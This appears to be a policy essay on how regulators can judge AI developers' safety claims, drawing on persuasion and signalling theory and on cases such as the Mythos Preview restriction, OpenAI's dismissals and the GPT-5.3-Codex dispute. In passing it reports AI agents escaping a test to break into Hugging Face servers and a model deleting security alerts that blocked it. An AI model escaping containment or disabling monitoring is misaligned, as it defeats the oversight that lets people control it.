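In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, inviting someone with the opposite interest to argue back returns a fully open-minded listener to their prior belief. Whenever one side offers an account that moves the listener's belief, the other can offer one that fits the data better and moves it less. The exchange ends with an account on which the data were inevitable whether or not the system was safe. That account has the maximum fit of 1, but the listener learns nothing from it. A regulator that heard a developer and a campaign group argue over the same tests, and chose between their accounts by fit, could therefore disregard informative evidence.

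An honest opponent is also at a disadvantage if it insists on giving the true account, including the noise. In the entrepreneur example, a persuader can raise the investor's forecast to 99% when the opponent gives the true account. The persuader can reach only 76% when the opponent offers a tidier but untrue account that leads to the correct forecast, but a public body can hardly do that.

### Accounts prepared for every result

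Making the developer speak before the results arrive may not solve the problem if it can offer several accounts. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader in this position. With only one account, the prior must be a weighted average of the beliefs that the possible results would produce, so if one result raises belief, another must lower it. With several accounts, the listener can adopt a different one after each result, and belief can rise every time. In Aina's example, a politician tells voters before an election both that the system is fair and that it is rigged. Voters who expect him to win fairly believe the first account if he wins and the second if he loses.

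A developer might similarly announce, "If the model fails the tests, it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the tests are good enough to show us which safeguards to build." Under Aina's limit, such a set of explanations is possible only if the caps described earlier add up to at least 1 across all possible results. To raise belief from 0.5 to 0.9 after either of two results, the caps are 0.56 each, so the developer can do it. From 0.2, they are 0.22 each, so it can't, although it could still raise belief to 0.4 either way. At a prior of exactly 0.5 with two results, the persuader can produce any beliefs. It can do so from any prior if it convinces the listener that an impossible further result could occur, because each explanation can then assign its spare probability to that result.

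Honest test results don't necessarily protect the listener either. In *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023), a well-meaning researcher supplies the data, a biased politician interprets them, and a voter doesn't know whose account is right. The voter thinks a policy is 40% likely to be good and will support it at 50%. If the researcher's study always reveals the truth, unfavourable evidence has a probability of 0.6. When it appears, the politician claims that good policies always produce such evidence and bad ones do so two-thirds of the time. Under that account, the evidence had a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8, so the account fits better than the true one and raises the voter's belief to 50%. The voter therefore supports the policy whatever the evidence, and would be better off on average with no study.

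Jain's best study gives unfavourable evidence for every bad policy and for half of the good ones. Such evidence has a probability of 0.8, which the politician's explanation can't exceed, and it lowers the voter's belief that the policy is good to 25%. A public testing body that used this design would have to build in false alarms, which is hard to recommend when half of the good systems would look bad. A minister who reads the results alongside the developer's commentary might need this protection, but a regulator that ran the test itself doesn't, because it knows how the results came about.

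Jain also finds that the interpreter is equally persuasive before and after the data arrive, provided it can offer a menu of accounts. By this reasoning, an early deadline for the developer's rationale achieves nothing unless the developer must also commit to a single account.

### What people do in experiments

To test the theory in *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) recruited people online to act as advisers and investors. Each pair saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success could have changed only then. The adviser sent the investor a date for the change and a success rate for each period, and the investor then estimated the current rate. Investors earned more if their estimate was accurate. A third of advisers also earned more if it was accurate,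 a third if it was high and a third if it was low. Investors knew these odds but not which kind of adviser they had.

The advisers knew the true rates and date in one condition and only what the investors knew in another, with 360 participants in each. In both, advisers shifted investors' estimates towards their own interests. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), the plan for a follow-up, puts persuasion in the second condition at 4.8 percentage points. That shift is small, but these advisers could offer only an interpretation of what investors already knew.

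The participants in the second condition then played five more rounds, in which a computer adviser competed with the human one. The computer always gave the correct current rate, but the researchers varied how well its date and earlier rate fitted the data. When they fitted well, investors chose the human's account 7.8 points less often. Human advisers facing a computer account that fitted well also sent accounts that fitted better and made less biased claims. In the first of these rounds, the computer's account was entirely true, and investors still chose the human's 49% of the time. Some of those human accounts came from advisers paid to be accurate, so not all of these choices were mistakes about the company's prospects.

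Barron and Fries also tested three ways of protecting investors, each with 180 participants. These were revealing the adviser's incentives, asking investors to form their own view first, and hiding the company's record from the adviser. None brought the average investor measurably closer to the truth. Revealing incentives helped investors whose adviser was lying, but about 30% of the accounts from advisers with a conflict of interest were truthful, and distrusting those may have hurt investors.

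The participants were playing for a bonus of £3.75. A regulator's staff would have more expertise and time, but their data would be much harder to interpret than ten successes and failures.

### A listener who asks why

A fully rational investor would have ignored the advisers who had no extra information. When the adviser does know more, such an investor considers what each kind of adviser would claim about the current rate. In Barron and Fries's analysis of that case, the date and the earlier rate make no difference, because a biased adviser can always choose them to fit the data.

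Bauch and Foerster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, pair this suspicious listener with a persuader who knows how the data came about. As in Sobel and Crawford's theory, the persuader can credibly convey only a range, here a group of accounts that contains the true one. The persuader does worse than with a trusting listener, whatever the truth is. The listener sometimes does worse too, because suspicion can block messages that would have helped both. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a stricter listener, who accepts a causal account only if the data rule out every alternative. A regulator that applied this standard would accept very few safety cases.

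A more practical way to be suspicious is to count the accounts the developer could have written. In the red-team example, it could have dated the rebuild after any of the first four rounds. A rebuild on the date it chose makes the record five times as probable as a constant success rate does, but averaged over all four dates, a rebuild makes the record only 2.3 times as probable. If the regulator had thought beforehand that one developer in five would rebuild its safeguards, it should put the chance that the safeguards will hold in the next round at 64%, compared with the developer's 80%. The change log could then raise or lower that figure substantially.

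### Fixing the meaning before the test

Regulators can avoid much of this guesswork by having the developer state, before testing, what each result would mean. The statement should be a single account that covers every result that could really occur. For the biological weapons tests, it might look like this, with invented figures and the regulator's starting belief of 70%:

| Result | Probability if the model lacks the ability | Probability if it has the ability | Belief afterwards that it lacks the ability |
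| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails every step | 0.80 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Completes some steps | 0.19 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Completes the whole task | 0.01 | 0.40 | 6% |

The probabilities in each middle column add up to 1, so the developer can't claim that every result would be reassuring. If the model completes some steps, the developer can't dismiss them as steps any textbook explains, because it has already accepted that this result would lower confidence to 53%.

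Agreeing on the table delays testing, and the developer may resist giving figures that it finds hard to defend. It may also have run the tests privately and filled in the table afterwards, so the table is most useful for tests that someone else designs and runs. The developer can also evade the commitment by giving almost the same probabilities in both columns. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader who has to stay consistent over time loses nothing by insisting, until the moment of decision, that the data so far are uninformative. The regulator should reply that an uninformative result can't support release either.

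Testers may discover a real explanation that nobody had thought to put in the table, such as that the model had seen the answers during training. The regulator should consider a late explanation and can accept it, but it should label the explanation as late and give it no credit for fitting the results that prompted it.

The closest experimental evidence on fixing explanations before the results are known is discouraging, because hiding the record from advisers did not help the average investor. But those advisers knew the true rates and could guess roughly what the record looked like, and nobody required them to say in advance what each possible record would mean.

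The regulator should also get a rival account of the results from someone other than the developer. Barron and Fries's results suggest that a developer that expects a strong rival will claim less. Producing a rival account mostly takes skilled labour, as did the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case. The rival author may also be biased, and if both sides write after seeing the results, both accounts can fit all the known data without predicting anything new. The regulator should therefore compare the accounts by how well they predict data that neither author has seen.

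For the red-team example, this could mean five more rounds. The developer's account predicts that the safeguards will hold about 80% of the time, and the rival account, which assumes a constant success rate, predicts 57%. If they hold in all five rounds, the results favour the developer's account by a ratio of about 3.7. If they hold in only two, the results favour the rival by about 2.7. Neither result would settle the matter, and five rounds of skilled attack might delay the release by weeks. If both accounts predict the same thing, new data can't help and the regulator needs a different kind of test.

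The developer must not be free to change its explanation when new data contradict it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of the management book *Good to Great* (2001), in which Jim Collins explained how eleven companies had risen above the rest. The companies' past share returns were eight times as probable under the explanation that their performance had really changed as under the explanation that it had not. Over nearly twenty more years, the companies did slightly worse than average, and the first explanation lost its advantage. Collins replied that his analysis of their success still held even if the companies had stopped following the formula, and he later wrote a book about how great companies fall. A developer whose safeguards failed in the next five rounds could likewise blame a later software update, and the regulator would need another set of rounds to test that explanation.

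## What a developer's conduct shows about its motives

A delay can cost a developer far more than an explanation does, so a regulator might expect to learn more from what a developer does than from what it says. The theory of when this works began with job applicants. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that employers would pay more for educated workers even if education taught them nothing useful, because studying is easier for able people. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certificate and 1 to everyone else. Earning the certificate takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for able workers and 1.5 for the others. Since the certificate raises pay by 1, only able workers find it worth earning. It therefore identifies them to employers without making anyone more productive.

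The same condition applies to developers:

> Cost to a careful developer < value of being trusted < cost to a careless developer

Suppose a developer can earn the regulator's trust by delaying, and that trust is worth $50 million to it. If the delay costs a careful developer $30 million and a careless one $80 million, the careful developer gains $20 million by delaying and the careless one would lose $30 million, so only careful developers delay. Now suppose computing power is so short that neither could have served many customers anyway, and the delay costs each of them only $10 million. Both gain $40 million by delaying, so both delay, and the regulator can't tell from the delay which one is careful.

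The same delay can cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Both might lose $80 million in revenue, but the careful developer expects the extra testing to prevent accidents that it would have paid $50 million to avoid. The delay is informative because of that difference, which a regulator would miss if it looked only at lost revenue. If the regulator's trust were worth $100 million, careless developers would delay too, and the delay would no longer distinguish them from careful ones.

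An official often won't know whether a developer was short of computing power. Suppose 60% of developers are careful and always delay, while careless ones delay only when computing power is short, which is true of 30% of them:

> Chance that a developer that delays is careful = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 83%

If 80% of careless developers were short of computing power, the figure would be only 65%. The regulator can therefore learn about a developer's motives from its server records.

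Rosenstock raises two further problems with signals of this kind. Some are easy to fake. A developer could claim to have delayed a March launch when the model was never going to be ready by then, if nobody outside the company had seen the launch plan. Other signals may be too expensive to send while staying competitive, so a careful developer with little money may be unable to send them. A regulator that treated every release without a delay as a sign of carelessness would be unfair to that developer.

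### Acts that nobody expected

Bayes' rule fails when a developer does something the regulator thought no developer would do. The regulator had assigned the act zero probability whatever the developer's motives, so applying the rule requires dividing zero by zero. Game theorists have proposed ways to fill this gap by asking what kind of developer could have hoped to gain from the act.

The best known is the Intuitive Criterion, from *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps (1987). It rules out any type of developer that would have been worse off for the act even if the regulator had responded in the way that type most wanted. Suppose developers normally submit only the public version of a model, and the partial trust this earns from the regulator is worth $25 million to careful and careless developers alike. The developer whose model failed every biological weapons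 test unexpectedly hands over a version without the refusals and invites the regulator's testers to spend two months on it. That costs a careful developer $15 million and a careless one $40 million, because the testers will probably find something the careless developer has to fix. Full trust is worth $50 million, so a careless developer could end up with at most $10 million, less than the $25 million from submitting only the public version. A careful developer could end up with $35 million. The regulator should therefore conclude that this developer is careful.

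If the offer cost a careless developer only $20 million, it could end up with $30 million, and the Intuitive Criterion would no longer rule out a careless developer making the offer. A stricter test, called D1, compares how favourable the response must be for each type to gain. The careful developer gains if the response is worth more than $40 million, and the careless one only if it is worth more than $45 million. Because the careful developer gains from every response that benefits the careless one, and from some that don't, a regulator applying D1 attributes the offer to the careful developer.

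Under D1, the regulator becomes certain because of a $5 million difference that no regulator could measure. If the offer actually cost careful developers $21 million, the test would give the opposite conclusion. Cho and Kreps's D1 builds on *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* by Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel (1987). The basic test in that paper requires only that the odds not move towards the type with less to gain. Under that test, a regulator that began 60% confident in the developer would stay at 60% or go higher, which seems about as much as rough cost estimates can support.

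Both tests also assume that the regulator has listed every type of developer. A developer that wanted a defence contract might lose little by making the same offer, for reasons unrelated to safety, and real companies usually have several motives at once.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said in the system card that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Both defenders and attackers could use that ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

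OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared the announcement to building a bomb and then selling shelters to chosen customers for $100 million, and suggested that fear was an effective way to justify keeping AI in a few hands. Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a different explanation, that Anthropic lacked computing power. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that the suspicion had spread beyond OpenAI by May, although Anthropic maintained that its motive was purely safety.

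| Interpretation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic feared attacks | Defenders get the model first, the hacking ability stays restricted after a public release, and outside testers confirm that ability |
| Anthropic lacked computing power | It gives little usage away, and it widens access to the whole model as supply grows |
| Anthropic wanted publicity | It exaggerates the danger, favours prestigious customers, and releases the model when attention is most valuable |

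The original terms do little to distinguish these motives. Apple and Microsoft are sensible choices for securing software, but any AI company would also like to have them as customers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough at the listed prices for the model to read about 4 trillion tokens (fragments of words) or write 0.8 trillion. A company very short of computing power would hesitate to promise that, though serving some fifty organisations takes far less computing power than serving the public. The credits also fit badly with Altman's picture of a $100 million shelter, because they were free. But companies often use free credits to win customers, and partners would pay once the credits ran out.

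Anthropic's conduct in June is more informative. It released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company credited stronger guardrails for the release. On the same day, it gave approved organisations Mythos 5, which Quartz (2026) describes as the same model with some cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A shortage of computing power can't explain why Anthropic released one version to the public and withheld the other, since both should need about the same computing power to run. A desire for publicity could explain it, because exclusivity raises demand, but fear of attacks explains it more directly.

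Computing power seems to have been short. Quartz reports that Fable 5 would be included in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, and that subscribers would then need credits until supply caught up with demand. Anthropic could evidently release a model during a shortage by rationing it, so a shortage in April would not have forced it to withhold Mythos Preview. But if there was a shortage then, Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model than it appeared to, and the restriction is weaker evidence of the company's caution.

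Outsiders can infer very little about Anthropic's motives from the timing. The public release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, when it would want its best product to be earning money, but two months is also a believable time to spend on guardrails. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card, and outsiders can learn more about a developer from a voluntary act than from a compulsory one. But no published rule set out when the restriction should end, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic ended it for the reason it gave.

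Altman's objection is sound as a general point, because a company that profits from fear has reason to spread it whether or not the danger is real. OpenAI also profits if customers think a rival's model is overrated or its servers are full, so its own explanations are cheap talk too. Testing the model avoids relying on either company's account. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* found the company's case credible, but noted that OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that proved overblown. Lee mentions outside analysis suggesting that Mythos was less of an advance than Anthropic had implied. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to assess cyberattacks and other risks. A regulator could ask those testers what they found, which would test the publicity interpretation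 better than any argument about Anthropic's character. The warning also revealed to rivals how far Anthropic had got, which is a disadvantage in Ding's model of warnings but an advantage to a company that wants to impress investors.

Judging by the public record, fear of misuse was probably a real reason for the restriction, but there is much less evidence that it was the only one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

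On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

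OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said each had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, but gave no details. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

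The researchers gave a more detailed account. Korbak said he was told, verbally and without examples, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he called the dismissals "pretextual". OpenAI's reason for dismissing Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. They say she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. They also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

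If OpenAI found serious violations and would have dismissed these people whatever their views, it should have records of the violations, a written policy that predates them, and a history of treating other employees the same way. If it wanted to punish outspoken staff or discourage contact with evaluators, less outspoken employees who did similar things should still have their jobs, and its relationship with METR should be getting worse. OpenAI may also have tightened its rules after a summer of leaks and incidents, and both sides may be sincerely describing the same conduct in different ways.

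Much of the public evidence fits all three explanations. Employers commonly refuse to discuss dismissals, for legal reasons and to protect privacy, so OpenAI's silence about particulars is only slight evidence of a pretext. Dismissing safety researchers while the public was already worried about the company's agents was bound to hurt its reputation whether it was enforcing a rule or silencing critics, so the damage doesn't help show which it was doing.

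The two sides agree on some of the facts. The researchers acknowledge that Wang opened the email, and that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders. The dispute is over whether they had permission. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues write that, for the Hugging Face investigation, internal policies "were being developed in real time". A dated copy of the policy would do much to settle that disagreement. Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's exchanges with his managers should also exist in writing. OpenAI could use its own files to disprove the researchers' claims if they were false, but nobody outside the company can check OpenAI's claim. This favours the researchers only modestly, because a company may stay silent on its lawyers' advice even when its files support it.

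The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would examine its safety work from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's assignment as a search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with freedom to set its own priorities within the agreed access. This counts only weakly against the idea that OpenAI wanted to be rid of METR, because dropping METR a month after the dismissals would have looked terrible, and OpenAI might have kept it on either way. If OpenAI would choose METR nine times in ten after an honest dismissal and six times in ten after a retaliatory one, the choice raises the odds that the dismissals were honest by a factor of only 1.5.

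The limits on the programme are weak evidence in the other direction. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo Research, another of the four, without prior approval, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The evidence is weak because a company that had just found real mishandling of information would probably control these conversations too.

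Public facts do not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. The best evidence would be a comparison with how it treated other employees after similar lapses, and only the company or someone with legal powers could make that comparison.

A regulator has reason to act before it knows the motive. Employees who believe that three colleagues lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator will talk less, even if they are mistaken. California's SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not obviously protect employees who talk to METR, which is neither. The regulator could offer its own reporting channel and make sure that staff know about it.

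### Two worlds with the same record

Critics of Anthropic's leadership have argued more generally that conduct cannot reveal motives. They point to decisions that seem at odds with the company's mission, such as loosening its safety policy and seeking investment from Gulf states. The leadership's explanation for each decision presumably convinced staff. The leaders may be trustworthy, in which case the explanations are true and each decision was the best available way to pursue the mission. But they may instead have stopped reliably pursuing the mission and be good at persuading people who know less than they do. Outsiders would see the same decisions in either case, and employees are only slightly better placed, because they would hear convincing explanations either way.

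The second world may be less plausible than the first. Anthropic employs people who left OpenAI in protest at its leaders' conduct, and they would be hard to deceive for years. A more likely worry is a third world, in which the leaders mean well but judge their own decisions too kindly, report events selectively without noticing, or let things slip in a large organisation. Since they would believe their own explanations, the regulator could not tell from their sincerity which world it was in.

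The two-worlds argument works if trustworthy and untrustworthy leaders would act alike on every occasion. The best reply is that they wouldn't when the right choice costs them different amounts, and that small differences add up over a long record. Suppose trustworthy leaders choose safety over revenue 60% of the time when the two conflict, and untrustworthy leaders 40% of the time. Each costly choice then favours trustworthiness by a ratio of 1.5, and each failure to make one counts against it by the same ratio. If the occasions are independent:

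| Costly choices in 20 occasions | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | 26 to 1 in favour |
| 12 | 5 to 1 in favour |
| 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 | 5 to 1 against |

A single decision proves little about a developer's motives, but if the developer made a sacrifice in fourteen of twenty decisions, that would be strong evidence. Acts that require no sacrifice never add up in this way, so a regulator learns nothing from a hundred essays about AI risk if leaders would publish them whatever their motives.

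The table depends on a fair list of the occasions when safety and revenue conflicted. A company's critics and its press office each remember the occasions that support their case, so the regulator should decide what counts as a conflict before looking at how the company resolved each one. Twenty decisions that follow from one strategy may be closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Leaders who expect an audience can also favor safety in public and revenue in private, so internal decisions that they never expected to publish are especially valuable evidence.

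The restriction of Mythos Preview would belong on Anthropic's list. How much it should count depends on how much revenue the company gave up, which depends on how much spare computing power it had in April.

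## Safety commitments that can be read in two ways

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without publishing a rule for when the restriction would end. A regulator can judge a developer by comparing its actions with its published commitments, but only if people agree on what those commitments mean. In February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow their safety frameworks, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the meaning of one row of a table in OpenAI's framework.

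### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, the framework's table includes the entry "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards protect against harm the model causes by itself, as opposed to harm it helps a malicious user cause.

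On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that carries out long programming tasks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

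The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability. It had already given this reading in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

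At the time, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since acted against OpenAI, but apparently over later events. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

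California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The first allegation resembles the Midas Project's complaint, but his office describes the suit as one over cybersecurity incidents, so a court may never decide what the framework required in February.

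### What the framework meant

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's cybersecurity row, in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI wrote there that a model with long-range autonomy might compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks if it could get around sandboxing or monitoring. The next column, which lists the safeguards, does not mention autonomy.

That layout supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put conditions in the safeguards column, where safeguards against misuse are "for external deployment" and those against misalignment are for large-scale internal deployment. It could have added a condition about autonomy there if it had wanted one. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims a developer could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. On this reading, OpenAI could still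 have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to make the argument with evidence in a Safeguards Report, and its internal Safety Advisory Group would have had to find the argument sufficient.

OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose better. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the framework tells staff to work out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment and choose safeguards to address it. The only risk in the row that calls for misalignment safeguards is the one involving long-range autonomy. If the model can't act independently for long, those safeguards have little to prevent. Another table links long-range autonomy to a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with a High capability. This shows OpenAI thought of the two together, but also makes the cybersecurity entry look redundant if that entry applies only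 to autonomous models.

On balance, the wording favours the Midas Project, although an honest reader could reach OpenAI's interpretation. Months earlier, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the document guaranteed no particular practices.

OpenAI's later explanation can't settle what the text means, because a developer could have written it whether it had always meant the narrower rule or had just noticed how burdensome the broader one was. The company published its reading before the Midas Project complained, so it was not just answering a critic. But it did so with the first model that triggered the clause, when the broader reading had just become burdensome. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards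 Report on internal deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the stronger monitoring the company introduced that summer used about 20% of the computing power it monitored.

Better evidence would be records from before the release, such as drafts of the table from early 2025, emails about the autonomy condition, or a plan to build the safeguards for the first High model. OpenAI would hold any such records, and a regulator with subpoena power could demand them.

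### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's spokesperson said that proxy evaluations had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed this. The system card lists TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, as an example of a proxy. In the same card, OpenAI concedes that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

OpenAI therefore applied different standards of proof to two abilities of the same model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. Applying the cybersecurity standard to autonomy would have required tests good enough to rule out long-range autonomy.

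The two abilities also overlap. The framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out enough actions in sequence, without human direction, to accomplish something like a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyber operations from start to finish, which sounds like much the same ability. The definitions differ, since autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and a model can qualify as High just by automating the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws.

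The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off alerts that blocked its progress. It then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

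However, the simulated networks had no defenders who might have stopped the attack. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and testers had to restart it. It solved none of Irregular's challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. These findings support OpenAI's view, but a simple program may be enough to restart the model when it stops.

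The Hugging Face incident in July revived the argument. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, saying the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". But the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Their conduct shows what OpenAI's models could do by July but is only weak evidence about a model from February.

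Later tests could settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but a later explanation could not. As long as OpenAI still has the model, someone can give it long tasks and see how far it gets. Even on the narrower reading, evidence of long-range autonomy would not prove that OpenAI had broken its framework. The framework sets no threshold for long-range autonomy and leaves judgments about capability thresholds to the company's assessment of all the evidence, so OpenAI could have followed its procedure and been wrong.

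A regulator should estimate the two questions separately, because OpenAI's defence fails if either answer goes against it. Suppose a regulator thinks OpenAI's reading of the text is 40% likely to be right and the model is 80% likely to have lacked long-range autonomy. If the questions are independent, then:

> Chance that the defence holds = 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%

Proof that the model lacked autonomy would raise this only to 40%, while proof that OpenAI's reading was right would raise it to 80%. With these made-up figures, the regulator would learn more from the old drafts than from new tests.

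### What SB 53 requires

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses internally that circumvent oversight. The developer largely chooses its own thresholds and mitigations.

The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a large developer says about its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt only if it is both reasonable and made in good faith.

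The good-faith exemption covers statements but not the duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own rule, its statement that it was "confident in our compliance" could be exempt, but the company could still have broken the law by leaving out the safeguards. Arguing that the text is ambiguous therefore helps OpenAI more against the charge about its statement than against the charge that it didn't follow its framework.

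The $1 million maximum penalty applies to both kinds of violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Before passing the bill, lawmakers lowered the maximum from $10 million and added a good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audit-rate calculation for false rationales showed that a $1 million fine adds little deterrence when a release is worth $100 million.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to strengthen its cybersecurity protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the legislative session was almost over and the changes might not pass in time. None of OpenAI's requests addressed who decides what an ambiguous framework means.

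The disputed table may matter less in future cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is by its own account the document that fulfils the company's duty under SB 53. It overlaps with much of the Preparedness Framework but does not tie cyber capability to misalignment safeguards. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its own approach, but a regulator enforcing SB 53 would presumably start with the newer, vaguer document.

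Anthropic also has two documents. Gallagher objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's detailed commitments are in a voluntary policy, while the framework it wrote for SB 53 has no binding mitigations. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which is a party to these arguments, but a developer that must obey whatever it publishes does have a reason to publish less.

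### Who should bear the cost of unclear wording

Courts have long had to interpret unclear documents that one side wrote. A regulator could use any of the courts' methods to interpret a safety framework, although a framework is not a contract.

One way to interpret an ambiguous commitment is to read it against the company that wrote it. Courts often do this with insurance policies, because the insurer chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. California's Civil Code has the same rule for contracts, but only when other ways of interpreting the text have failed. This rule would favour the Midas Project in the February dispute, and OpenAI's own description of the wording as ambiguous would help its critics. A court might hesitate to fine a company under an unclear rule, since defendants usually get the benefit of the doubt when a penalty is at stake, but that objection is weaker when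 the defendant wrote the rule.

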